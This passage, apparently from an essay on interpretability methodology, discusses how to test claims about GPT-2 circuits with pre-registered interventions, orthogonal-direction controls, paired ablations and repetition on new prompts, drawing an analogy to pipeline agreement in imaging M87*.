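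The last step is to change the network and see whether the claim predicts the result. Before making the change, the researcher should write down the predicted size of the effect. For GPT-2, that could be how much accuracy will fall after removing the late heads, and how much less it will fall after removing the same number of early heads. It is better to use a score and replacement activations that weren't used to find the heads, because otherwise the test relies on some of the same assumptions it is meant to check.

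A control is essential. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing activations along a supposedly meaningful direction had the expected effect on behaviour, but so did changing them along a direction at right angles to it. Without that control, the researchers could easily have concluded that the first direction was special.

A failed intervention can also mislead if another pathway compensates. Removing parts in pairs can reveal this, but GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, which form 12,090 pairs, so the researcher would have to test a selection. Barez and colleagues also warn that an intervention can work in one setting and fail in another. The researcher should therefore repeat a successful intervention on new kinds of prompts.

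Running a full check on every claim would take too many resources. In their earlier work on M87*, Doboszewski and Elder suggest that astronomers may need fewer pipelines once agreement between pipelines has established trust in the algorithms. Interpretability researchers could likewise use fewer pipelines when they study the same task in a closely related model. This would be riskier with a new architecture, because the earlier agreement might depend on a mechanism that the new network doesn't have.
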